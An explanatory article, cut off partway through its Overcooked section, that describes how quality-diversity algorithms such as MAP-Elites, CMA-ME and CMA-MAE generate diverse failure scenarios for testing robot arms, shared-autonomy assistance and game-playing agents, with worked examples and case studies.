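# Quality-diversity scenario generation for testing robots, autonomous vehicles and game-playing agents

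## How quality-diversity search generates test scenarios

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a large collection of solutions, each as good as possible of its kind, instead of a single best one. It comes from evolutionary computation, which borrows mutation and selection from biology, and its early uses were robot gaits and video-game levels. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it for testing, where each solution is a simulated situation and a good solution is one in which a robot, vehicle or game-playing program performs badly. A successful search produces a map of many different failures and the conditions under which each occurs.

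### The testing problem

In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of his laboratory's work on the subject, Nikolaidis (2024) gives the example of a robot arm that helps someone steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. Participants in a user study manage this without trouble. Then the robot goes into a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the person forgets to pour out the water. The robot lifts the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the torque limit of its joints and drops the pot.

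The failure occurs only when a long reach coincides with a distracted person, which would rarely happen in a study in one laboratory kitchen. Road tests of vehicles have the same weakness, since a car encounters only the situations that arise on its route. Simulation makes each trial cheaper, but testers still have to choose which situations to simulate, because object positions and human movements vary continuously and nobody can run them all.

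One way to generate test scenarios is to draw them at random from a model of the environment and the people in it. This shows how the system behaves on average if the model is right, but it is unlikely to find failures in the tails of the distribution, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) point out in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*. Another way is to have an optimiser search for the situation in which the system does worst. This finds a failure, but often a useless one. For a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, the worst case is a user who always pushes the stick in the wrong direction, which is easy to find and will almost never happen. A designer would rather know how noisy a user's inputs can become before the robot's assistance fails, or how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to tell which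 one the user wants. Quality-diversity search helps answer such questions by looking for the worst case at each level of noise and at each distance.

### Objective, measures and archive

The system under test is the robot, vehicle or agent being tested. Its policy, the programmed or learned rule that determines its next action from what it observes, stays fixed throughout the search. The search varies the scenario, which consists of an environment and the behaviour of any people or other agents in it. A list of numbers called the scenario parameters defines each scenario. In the kitchen example, these would include the coordinates of the pot and the stove, and numbers that govern how the simulated person acts.

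Running a scenario in a simulator yields two kinds of result. The objective (f) is the score that the search maximizes. When the goal is to find failures, it is usually a measurement of bad performance, such as how long the robot takes. The measures (m), also called behaviour characteristics, descriptors or features, are quantities along which scenarios should differ, such as the distance between the pot and the stove. High and low values of a measure are neither good nor bad. The tester chooses measures based on which differences between failures they want to see.

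In its ideal form the task is to find, for every possible combination of measure values, the scenario with the highest objective. Since there are infinitely many combinations, the usual algorithms divide the range of the measures into a grid of M cells. This grid is the archive. It stores at most one scenario per cell, the highest-scoring one so far, and that scenario is the cell's elite. If θ₁ to θ_M stand for the parameters of the elites, the aim becomes

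maximise J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

where an empty cell contributes zero. The sum J is the QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, introduced as a common yardstick for such algorithms. Researchers usually report it together with coverage, the share of cells that hold a scenario. They need both, because ten mild failures and five severe ones can add up to the same QD-score.

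The sum gives every cell the same weight. Pugh, Soros and Stanley treat the equal importance of all parts of the measure space as a defining assumption of the field. An archive therefore doesn't show how often a failure will happen in use. A cell for users who are almost perfectly steady takes up the same space on the map as a cell for users who move at random, however many people of each kind there are.

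### MAP-Elites

The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it in full. Applied to testing, it runs as follows:

1. Generate a number of random scenarios, simulate them and put each in its cell. Where several fall into one cell, keep the highest-scoring.
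2. Pick one of the stored elites at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Copy it and add a small random amount to each of its parameters.
4. Simulate the new scenario and record its objective and its measures.
5. Find the cell to which the measures point. If the cell is empty, store the new scenario there. If not, keep whichever of the two scenarios has the higher objective.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

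In a small example with made-up numbers, four parameters describe a kitchen scenario: the positions of the pot and the stove along a three-metre counter, and the lengths of two pauses by the simulated person, each up to three seconds. The first measure is the distance between pot and stove (near is under 1 metre, middle is 1 to 2, far is over 2). The second is the total length of the pauses (short is under 2 seconds, medium is 2 to 4, long is over 4). The archive therefore has three by three cells. The objective is the time the task takes, with a cut-off at 60 seconds. The search starts with two random scenarios, A and B, and then runs for five iterations.

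| Iteration | Parent | New scenario (pot, stove, pause 1, pause 2) | Distance | Total pause | Time | What happens | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A: 1.0, 1.6, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.6 m | 2.5 s | 22 s | fills near/medium | 22 |
| Start | none | B: 0.8, 2.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.3 m | 1.4 s | 30 s | fills middle/short | 52 |
| 1 | B | 0.6, 2.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.7 m | 1.5 s | 27 s | loses to B | 52 |
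| 2 | B | C: 0.5, 2.6, 0.6, 1.1 | 2.1 m | 1.7 s | 41 s | fills far/short | 93 |
| 3 | A | D: 0.9, 1.7, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.8 m | 2.6 s | 35 s | replaces A | 106 |
| 4 | C | E: 0.3, 2.7, 1.2, 1.5 | 2.4 m | 2.7 s | 60 s | fills far/medium | 166 |
| 5 | E | F: 0.4, 2.9, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.5 m | 4.1 s | 38 s | fills far/long | 204 |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | empty | empty | F: 38 s |
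| Medium pauses | D: 35 s | empty | E: 60 s |
| Short pauses | empty | B: 30 s | C: 41 s |

Coverage has risen from two of the nine cells to five, or 56%. Scenario F scores far below its parent E, so an optimiser searching only for the longest time would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps F because it compares F only with scenarios in the same cell, where F is the worst case so far.

The search found the timeout in scenario E through two earlier scenarios. B, which showed no sign of a serious failure, led to C, which had a longer reach, and C led to E. Researchers call elites stepping stones because a scenario that is unremarkable in its own cell can be a small change away from a severe failure in another. Stepping stones also help the search reach rare corners of the archive. Drawing the example's four parameters uniformly at random would put about 31% of scenarios in the near/medium cell and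 only 2.5% in far/long, and the imbalance generally worsens as parameters are added. MAP-Elites reaches the far/long cell through neighboring cells.

Mouret and Clune looked for this effect in an experiment with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Most elites descended from parents in nearby cells, and in their sample no parent lay more than halfway across the map. But the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites passed through many distant regions. MAP-Elites also found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, probably because that algorithm got stuck on designs that looked promising early on.

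Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no set of parameters leads there, or because the search missed one that does. A low score in a filled cell is also inconclusive for a tester, because the search may have missed a higher one. An elite of 35 seconds proves that the robot can take that long under those conditions, but it might also be able to take 50.

Several groups have tried to make the search less wasteful by favouring promising parents instead of giving all parents an equal chance. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a parent's properties predict that its offspring will survive in the archive for a thousand generations. Some did, most clearly the length of the parent's ancestry, but choosing parents by those properties brought no gain. On a simulated walking robot, a moderate preference for high-scoring parents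 matched uniform choice, while a strong preference cut the QD-score by 44% in a smaller archive and by 64% in a larger one. The loss came from lower coverage, and the best single score barely changed. The experiments used standard robot benchmarks and an archive without fixed cells, so the result may not carry over in detail to test scenarios, but it gives some reason to keep choosing parents uniformly.

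### CMA-ME: searching for improvements to the archive

MAP-Elites randomly chooses both a parent and the direction in which to change it. There is a better way to choose the direction, because some directions are usually more promising than others. For example, if the cells on one side of the parent are already filled with severe failures and those on the other side are empty, the search should move towards the empty cells.

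CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy) is a standard optimiser. It samples a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have improved the score. It needs only the scores, not their gradient, so it suits simulators. By itself, though, it converges on one best solution.

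Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, combined the two methods into CMA-ME. Their idea was to change what CMA-ES ranks. Suppose a new scenario θ′ falls into a cell whose elite is θₑ. If it wins the cell, the QD-score rises by

Δ = f(θ′) − f(θₑ)

with f(θₑ) taken as zero if the cell was empty. In the kitchen example, scenario C earned 41 and scenario D earned 35 − 22 = 13. The rejected candidate in iteration 1 would have earned −3, so the archive stayed as it was. CMA-ME ranks candidates by this improvement instead of by f. In the original version, all candidates that open a new cell rank ahead of all those that improve an occupied one. The distribution then drifts towards wherever the archive is gaining most, and if a whole batch brings no improvement, the search restarts from a random elite. Several such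 searches run side by side and share one archive.

Fontaine and colleagues tested CMA-ME on the card game *Hearthstone*, searching for winning strategies with the length of the game and the number of cards in hand as measures. Each algorithm could evaluate 50,000 strategies. CMA-ME reached a QD-score of about 63,400, against 30,100 for MAP-Elites and 15,300 for CMA-ES. It also found the strongest strategy, which won 64% of its games, compared with 49% for the best from MAP-Elites and 43% for the best from CMA-ES. Fontaine and colleagues suspect that CMA-ES, a plain optimiser, converged on aggressive play because it wins a few games early in the search, before finding subtler strategies.

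### CMA-MAE: when every failure has the same score

CMA-ME can move away from a severe failure just as it gets close to finding it, which is a serious weakness for testing. Suppose a cell's elite has a value of 0.3 and the search finds a scenario of value 99 in that cell. The improvement is 98.7, so the search moves toward similar scenarios. If the next batch contains a scenario of value 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, so the search moves elsewhere even though that scenario is the best yet.

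Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, proposed CMA-MAE as a remedy. Each cell gets a threshold t, which starts at a minimum value, and the improvement becomes Δ = f − t. Whenever a scenario beats the threshold, the threshold rises part of the way towards the new score:

t ← (1 − a)·t + a·f

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the threshold rises. Nikolaidis illustrates it with a search that finds scenarios of value 100 in the same cell five times in a row. Under CMA-ME the improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With a = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, the threshold climbs to 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, and the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the incentive to keep searching there declines gradually. If a = 0, the threshold never moves and the method behaves like CMA-ES; if a = 1, it behaves like CMA-ME. Because a scenario can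 now enter a cell even if an earlier one scored higher, the method stores the best scenario of each cell separately.

The rule also causes a problem with timeouts. A robot simulation has to stop at some point, and every scenario in which the robot has not finished by then gets the same score, which is 60 in the kitchen. Once CMA-ME has put a timeout into each cell it can reach, further timeouts there do not improve the archive. All candidates then tie, so the ranking cannot guide the search, which restarts repeatedly.

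CMA-MAE breaks these ties. If a cell starts at threshold 0 and receives k timeouts, the next timeout there earns 60·(1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.1, the next timeout earns 20.9 in a cell that has had ten and 48.6 in a cell that has had two. The ranking therefore moves the search from cells with many past visits towards cells with few. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that this holds for any constant objective, as long as a lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds start below the constant.

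They tested the prediction on an artificial problem whose objective is completely flat over a wide region. After 10,000 iterations, CMA-MAE had filled 79% of the archive, MAP-Elites 47% and CMA-ME 35%. The explanation fits CMA-ME doing worse than the simpler MAP-Elites, which picks its directions at random and so doesn't need a ranking. Coverage was between 78% and 83% for values of a from 0.001 to 0.1, but 34% for a = 1 and 19% for a = 0.

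These results come from archives with two measures. With more measures, the cells become so large or so numerous that the method stalls. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran CMA-MAE on a similar flat problem with an archive of 10,000 cells. It covered 57% of the archive with two measures and 16% with ten. With ten, many candidates in a batch fall into the same cell, share its threshold and tie again. Their method replaces the separate thresholds with a neural network that predicts a smoothly varying one, and it covered about 80% in both cases. Testers have so far also kept to two or three measures because people can look at the resulting map.

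### From walking robots to a general framework for testing

Quality-diversity search grew out of work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who showed in 2008 that on some problems a search that rewards only new behaviour reaches the goal more reliably than one that rewards progress towards it. Later algorithms rewarded performance on the goal as well, but made each solution compete only with similar ones.

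MAP-Elites first appeared as a way to help a damaged robot walk again. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used it to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. The objective was speed, and the six measures were the share of time each leg spent on the ground. When the researchers broke or removed a leg, the robot tried gaits from different parts of the map and found one that worked after a median of eight trials, in about a minute. A single best gait would not have worked, because it relied on the damaged or missing leg.

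Game designers similarly needed varied levels that players could finish. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work, which includes dungeons, scenes for *Super Mario Bros* and levels in which the player dodges swarms of bullets. For the Mario scenes, quality meant being playable and simple, and the measures recorded which of the game's mechanics a player had used. A level generator of this kind becomes a test generator when the computer player is the system under test and the objective is failure instead of playability. Fontaine and Nikolaidis generated tests this way for robots that work with people, in their study of joystick-guided arms.

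The 2024 review by Nikolaidis sets out the general procedure as a loop of four steps, each with a difficulty of its own:

- Sampling the scenario parameters is the job of MAP-Elites, CMA-ME or CMA-MAE. The CMA methods slow down as scenarios grow more complex, because their computing cost rises with the square of the number of parameters.
- Generating the scenario means turning the numbers into a kitchen, a road or a game level. Many number lists describe impossible places, such as a pot out of the robot's reach, and a repair step can change them as little as possible until they are valid.
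- Evaluating the scenario means simulating it, several times over if chance plays a part. A surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the outcome, can stand in for most of these runs.
- Updating the archive decides which scenarios stay and, through the thresholds, where the search goes next.

The search uses only the scenario parameters and the resulting objective and measure values, so it can test a hand-written planner or an opaque neural network without access to its internals. Which failures it keeps depends partly on the measures the tester chooses. If two failures differ only in a way the tester didn't measure, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the higher-scoring one.

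## A joystick-guided robot arm that stops at the wrong object

People with limited use of their arms can steer a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a bottle or a fork. Steering every movement is slow, so many of these robot arms estimate what the user is reaching for and add their own motion towards it. When the estimate is wrong, the added motion works against the user. In a study presented at the 2021 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to map the conditions under which this happens. The arm's policy was hand-written and its code was public, so they could trace the failures the search found to particular parts of the program.

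### Shared autonomy and hindsight optimisation

Engineers call this mixture of human steering and robotic assistance shared autonomy, shared control or assistive teleoperation. They have also applied it to drones and robot-assisted surgery, and some systems use eye gaze or a brain-computer interface instead of a joystick. The difficulty is that the robot has to infer the user's goal from their inputs while it is moving.

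A simple design waits to assist until it can predict the goal, when one object is clearly more likely than the others. If two bottles stand close together, this may not happen until the robot's hand has almost reached them, and by then the user has done most of the work. Hindsight optimisation, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested, starts helping while the goal is still uncertain. It repeats two calculations throughout the movement.

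The first updates the probability of each bottle b after a joystick input u:

new P(b) ∝ P(u given b) × old P(b)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(u given b) comes from a model in which the user takes the most efficient path to the bottle they want, with some noise. Pushing the joystick to the left therefore raises the probability that the user wants the bottle on the left.

The second calculation chooses the arm's own motion, a. For each bottle the algorithm estimates C(a, b), the cost of reaching b that would remain after the motion, and it picks the motion with the lowest expected cost:

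minimise P(b₁)·C(a, b₁) + P(b₂)·C(a, b₂) + …

Suppose one bottle is ahead to the left, another is ahead to the right, and the user is equally likely to want either. Moving forward lowers both costs, while moving left lowers one and raises the other, so the arm moves forward. An exact solution would also have to consider everything the user might do next and how each input would change the probabilities, which is far too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by computing each cost as if the true goal became known right after the next motion.

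In the tested implementation, the velocity of the robot's hand is in effect the sum of two commands, one that moves the hand towards the likely bottles and one that follows the joystick.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis picked this algorithm because other groups used it widely and because it had worked well in their own experience. They also wanted a case in which testing the parts separately would not be enough. The inference determines where the arm moves, and the arm's position affects the inference, so a failure can arise from their interaction.

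### The simulated table and user

The test scene was a table with two or three bottles in front of a lightweight robot arm. The search could place each bottle anywhere in a 0.25 by 0.20 metre rectangle within the arm's reach. One bottle was the user's goal.

The simulated user's path began as a straight line from the robot's hand to that bottle, with five equally spaced waypoints. The search could shift each waypoint sideways by up to 0.05 metres. The user pushed the joystick towards the next waypoint with a strength proportional to the distance still to go. This rule imitated people in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's pilot studies, who pushed hard to correct the arm's path and eased off once the arm took over.

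A scenario with two bottles had nine parameters (four coordinates and five shifts), and one with three bottles had eleven. The objective was the time until the hand reached the user's bottle, and the simulation stopped after 10 seconds.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used three measures, two at a time:

- Distance between goals is the distance from the user's bottle to the nearest other bottle. It ranges from 0 to 0.32 metres, in 25 intervals. They expected small distances to make the user's intention harder to infer.
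- Input variation is the length of the vector formed by the five waypoint shifts, √(d₁² + … + d₅²). It is 0 for a perfectly straight path and at most 0.11, in 100 intervals.
- Estimated rationality is a number β between 0 and 1,000 that summarises how directly the user steered, in 101 intervals.

The third measure is based on a common model in which a person at position x chooses the motion u with probability proportional to exp(−β·cost), where the cost is the length of the motion plus the distance then remaining to the goal. If β is 0, all motions are equally likely. As β grows, the person heads more directly for the goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used this model only to analyze the user's inputs, which the five shifts had already produced. They updated a probability for each value of β at the start and at every waypoint, and recorded the most probable value at the end. The measure could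 therefore describe the inputs of any simulated user, however a tester generated them.

### How the three search methods compared

MAP-Elites began with 100 random scenarios and then altered stored ones, typically moving a bottle by about a centimetre and a waypoint by half a centimetre. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared it with random search, which drew all parameters uniformly from their ranges, and with CMA-ES, which searched only for long completion times. They then sorted the scenarios from these two methods into the same kind of archive. Each method ran five trials of 10,000 scenarios for each pair of measures, or 450,000 simulated interactions across all methods and pairs. One trial took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor.

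The last column below divides the QD-score by the number of filled cells, which gives the average completion time of the elites.

| Measures | Search | Coverage | QD-score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Random | 22.3% | 3,464 | 6.2 s |
| | CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | 7.3 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | 6.4 s |
| Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
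| | CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |
| Distance and variation, 3 bottles | Random | 41.9% | 7,586 | 7.2 s |
| | CMA-ES | 34.5% | 7,265 | 8.4 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 57.4% | 11,204 | 7.8 s |

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score in all three archives, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the first archive it filled about 1,590 of 2,525 cells, compared with 630 for CMA-ES and 560 for random search. No method can fill every cell, because two bottles cannot stand in the same place.

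The elites from CMA-ES have the longest average times because CMA-ES stayed in the parts of the archive where failures are common and found few quick scenarios. The higher average doesn't show that it found worse failures than MAP-Elites in the cells they shared. MAP-Elites also filled cells in which the arm works well, and a designer needs those cells too, to learn where the failures end.

### Why random sampling leaves most of the map empty

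Ten thousand random scenarios fill less than half of an archive with 2,500 cells because, as in the kitchen example, parameters drawn evenly from their ranges give unevenly spread measures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this behaviour-space distortion. For input variation, a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

Each shift d is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, so its average square is 0.05²/3 ≈ 0.00083. The squares of five shifts add up to 0.00417 on average, and

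√0.00417 ≈ 0.065.

Samples cluster around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The maximum is √5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.112, which a scenario reaches only if all five waypoints are at their limits. Roughly three quarters of samples fall between 0.05 and 0.08, which is 27% of the possible range, and only about 4 in 10,000 exceed 0.10.

At the other end of the scale are the steady users. For the variation to be below some radius r, the five shifts must form a point inside a five-dimensional ball of that radius, whose volume is (8π²/15)·r⁵ ≈ 5.264·r⁵. All possible points fill a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1. As long as r is at most 0.05, the ball fits inside the cube, and the probability is the ratio of the two volumes:

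P(variation < r) = 5.264 × (r/0.1)⁵

For r = 0.02 this gives 5.264 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0017, or about 17 samples in 10,000. Those samples fall in a region that covers 18% of the scale, or about 450 cells, so random search can fill fewer than 4% of them. For r = 0.01 the probability drops to about one in 19,000, so a tester who ran 10,000 random scenarios would probably never see a user that steady.

The distance between two bottles is also distorted, though less strongly, because it depends on two coordinate differences instead of five shifts. Fewer than 1% of random bottle pairs are more than 0.25 metres apart, the range that makes up the top fifth of the scale. Rationality is distorted most, because one waypoint off the line is enough to make low values of β more likely. Nearly all random scenarios therefore end up at the irrational end of the archive, and coverage falls to 22.3%.

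MAP-Elites gets around the distortion by building on scenarios it has already found. Once the archive holds a scenario with a variation of 0.03, a small random change to its waypoints has a better than one-in-three chance of producing a steadier user, whereas a new random sample has a 1.3% chance of falling below 0.03.

For input variation, a tester could also correct the distortion manually by sampling the vector's length first and then its direction. This works because the formula for input variation is known in advance. It doesn't work for a measure like estimated rationality, which depends on the hand's position at each waypoint and so can be computed only after the simulation has run.

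### A steady user and two bottles in a line

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different parts of the archives to find out why the arm had failed. They did this partly to check the simulator, since a timeout could also come from a fault in the software around the tested algorithm.

Much of the map looked as the researchers had expected. When the bottles were far apart and the user was steady, the arm did the task quickly. When the user was erratic, the inputs sometimes led the hand towards the wrong bottle. The algorithm then gave that bottle a higher probability, and the arm moved there and stayed.

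But some simulated users whose variation was close to zero also timed out. In one of these scenarios, one bottle stood close behind the other from the robot's viewpoint, and the user wanted the back one. The user steered almost perfectly towards it, but the hand stopped at the front bottle, which was on the way, and stayed there until time ran out, although the user was still pushing towards the back one.

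Neither measure described the alignment of the bottles. Two bottles 8 centimetres apart have the same distance between goals whether they stand side by side or in a column. The search found the column because it was one of the arrangements of close bottles that produced a timeout with a steady user, so it was kept as the highest-scoring scenario in its cell. Nothing steered CMA-ES towards this combination, because a timeout scores 10 seconds whether the user is steady or erratic, and erratic users are much easier to find.

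Fontaine and Nikolaidis read the code and found two causes for the stop. The first was the cost function. A bottle's cost is constant when the hand is far away. Within a certain distance, it falls linearly as the hand gets closer. Suppose the cost is 1 beyond 10 centimetres and the distance divided by 10 within that range. If the hand is 4 centimetres from the front bottle and 14 from the back one, their costs are 0.4 and 1, so the algorithm assigns the front bottle a higher probability of being the goal. The algorithm can therefore identify an object as the goal merely because the hand passes close to it, even though the only way to the back bottle leads past the front one.

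The second cause was that the user's inputs weakened as the hand neared a waypoint. The joystick command then became small, while the command towards the front bottle was at full confidence and pointed the other way. Suppose the command towards the bottle pulls the hand back at 2 centimetres per second, and the user pushes it forward at 0.5 centimetres per second for each centimetre left to the waypoint. The two commands cancel when the hand is 4 centimetres short of the waypoint, so it stops there.

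To check this explanation, Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the linear part of the cost function. The arm then reached the right bottle both in the column scenario and in a scenario with an erratic user. In a second check, they kept the original cost function and let the user push at full strength towards the goal. This also got the arm moving again, so a real user could always reach the bottle eventually, but only by working against assistance that is meant to save effort.

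The second check also shows how much the failure depends on the simulated user. People in the pilot studies pushed hard when the arm went wrong, but the simulated user's push depended only on the distance to the next waypoint, so it didn't grow when the hand stalled. A real person would probably notice the stall and push harder, so the same false inference would cause a delay and some annoyance instead of a 10-second timeout.

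Removing the linear cost permanently would make it harder for users to line up the hand with an object once they are close. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead suggest tying the threshold to the distance between the bottles, so that the cost starts to fall later when bottles stand close together. They also mention two ways to limit the algorithm's confidence. One penalizes motions that would put nearly all the probability on a single bottle, and the other always leaves some probability that the user will switch goals. In his later review, Nikolaidis reports that the laboratory used the generated failures to refine the cost function and prevent the arm from failing.

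### Two safe motions that blend into a collision

Fontaine and Nikolaidis then used the same method to compare hindsight optimisation with an older and simpler form of assistance. Policy blending computes the robot's motion and the user's motion separately and mixes them. In linear blending the mixture is a weighted average:

final motion = α × robot's motion + (1 − α) × user's motion

The weight α depends on how confident the robot is about the goal. Linear blending is easy to build and lets the user directly influence the arm, and in earlier experiments people preferred it for simple tasks. It has long been common in robotic wheelchairs, and *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, still describes it as a frequent starting point.

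Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, had already given a theoretical argument that blending the two motions is dangerous near obstacles, because the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead. The robot's motion is 10 centimetres per second forward and 4 to the right, and the user's is 10 forward and 6 to the left, so each would pass the obstacle on a different side. With α = 0.6, the sideways parts are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the right and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to the left. They cancel, and the arm moves straight into the obstacle.

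Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because linear blending still considers only one path from each side. Trautman argues that a much larger weight for the robot overrides a user who had chosen a perfectly good path, while a much larger weight for the user amounts to no assistance. He proved that linear blending is in general suboptimal whenever there are several good routes for the robot or several that the user might intend. "Suboptimal" here refers to a combined score for safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. Trautman proposed keeping all the safe routes under consideration and favouring the one closest to what the user seems to want, but the paper contained no experiments.

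In a test with the simulated arm, Fontaine and Nikolaidis put a single bottle on the table and an obstacle between it and the robot. With only one possible goal, the robot couldn't infer the wrong one, so any failures had to come from the way the algorithms combine the two motions. The search varied the sideways positions of the bottle and the obstacle, along with the same five waypoint shifts. Before the shifts, the user's path was the shortest one that avoided the obstacle. The weight α was 0.6, the highest value in a cautious published version of linear blending. A more aggressive version gives the robot full control once it is confident, and with one goal this version is identical to hindsight optimisation.

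The archive had three measures: the sideways distance between bottle and obstacle, the input variation, and whether the robot's hand hit the obstacle. The objective was again completion time, now with a limit of 15 seconds. The search generated 20,000 scenarios without repeated trials.

Linear blending filled 69% of its archive and hindsight optimisation 47%. The collision half of the archive was densely filled for linear blending and almost empty for hindsight optimisation, so higher coverage here suggests a less safe algorithm. With linear blending, the hand hit the obstacle even when the user's inputs were nearly perfect, because the robot and the user were avoiding it on opposite sides, which is the failure described in the theory. Once the bottle was far enough to one side for the hand to reach it along an almost straight path, only very erratic inputs led to a collision.

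Hindsight optimisation avoided the obstacle because it used the joystick input as evidence about the goal and the robot's own policy to determine the path. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attributed its few collisions to occasional delays in the simulator. It sometimes failed when the bottle was exactly behind the obstacle, because the hand swung back and forth between getting into position for a grasp and backing away until time ran out. The test set-up may have contributed to this, since Fontaine and Nikolaidis modelled the obstacle as a sphere and added a command that pushed the hand away whenever it touched the surface.

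Among scenarios without a collision, the average completion time was 7.95 seconds for linear blending and 6.70 seconds for hindsight optimisation. These averages don't predict how long a typical user would take, because they cover the slowest scenarios found and the two algorithms filled different cells. An earlier experiment with human participants also found hindsight optimisation faster. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give two reasons why linear blending is slower. Opposing motions partly cancel when it averages them, and a weak push from the user slows the average down even when both motions point the same way.

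### Reproduction on a real arm and the limits of the study

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real robot arm, with a person working the joystick, so the failures don't depend on the simulator. The reproductions don't show how often the failures would happen in someone's home, because the experimenters arranged the bottles to match the scenarios. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose a study in which participants who don't know about the failures use the arm with the objects in those places, to test whether people naturally steer in the ways that cause them.

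The simulated scenarios were also deterministic, so the same parameters always gave the same outcome. If the robot, the environment or the user acted partly at random, the search could archive a normally harmless scenario as a severe failure because of one unusual run. Averaging over repeated runs would guard against this, but each scenario would then need several simulations.

The choice of measures also caused problems. Rationality has no natural upper limit, so the steadiest users were grouped together in the archive's last interval, at 1,000, and the map did not show the differences between them. The most interesting failure depended on how the bottles were aligned, which nobody had thought to measure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend running the search with a first set of measures, looking at the failures, turning what they have in common into a new measure, and searching again. For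 this arm, the next measure would be how closely the bottles line up in front of the robot.

A longer version of the study appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2022 and added CMA-ME to the search methods. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) used a surrogate model for the same joystick task.

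## Overcooked kitchens that change how a robot and a person cooperate

*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) studies how much the layout of a simulated kitchen alone changes the way two cooks work together. The system under test is a planning program that controls one of the cooks. The search redesigns the whole room, whereas in the joystick study it moved two or three bottles on an otherwise empty table.

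### The cooking task

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players share a kitchen and prepare orders under a time limit. Researchers use a simplified version, Overcooked-AI, with two cooks on a grid. To make a soup, the cooks carry three onions to a pot, one at a time. The soup is ready 10 time steps later. One cook fetches a dish, fills it and takes it to the serving counter. In this study the team had to deliver two soups within 100 time steps.

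Most research on Overcooked-AI uses the same five kitchens. Good scores there can mislead, because the layout determines which skills a cook needs. If each cook has a pot and an onion dispenser nearby, a robot that never gives way does as well as one that does. The difference shows only in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass each other. A tester who designs kitchens by hand has to guess which arrangements will cause trouble. A kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles with eight tile types has 8¹⁵⁰ possible layouts, or about 2.9 × 10¹³⁵, and cooking is impossible in the vast majority of them.

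### Searching the inputs of a generative network

Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce kitchens that look as if a person had designed them. A GAN has two neural networks: a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a layout, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated layouts from human-made ones. The generator learns to produce layouts that the discriminator classifies as human-made, so they come to resemble the training examples. For these examples, the researchers rebuilt 77 levels from the two *Overcooked* games by hand and mirrored them to get 308.

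The trained generator turns any list of 32 numbers into a kitchen. These numbers are the scenario parameters, and CMA-ME searches over them instead of the tiles. The space of possible inputs is called the latent space, and a quality-diversity search through it is called latent space illumination.

*Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (Fontaine, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with scenes for *Super Mario Bros*. The objective was how far a game-playing program got through the scene, and the measures were the number of enemies and the number of tiles above a certain height. With 10,000 scenes each, CMA-ME filled 21.5% of the archive, MAP-Elites 19.4%, random search 11.1% and CMA-ES 8.0%. In a survey, 91 experienced players watched videos of ten scenes and rated those with more high tiles and more enemies as harder.

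The method did much worse when the measures described the program's actions, such as whether it stomped on an enemy or collected a coin. Every search method, including random search, found fewer than 10% of the 256 possible combinations of these actions, and even the human-made levels had produced only 20. The program ran to the right edge as fast as it could and ignored coins, so changing the scene could not bring out many of the combinations.

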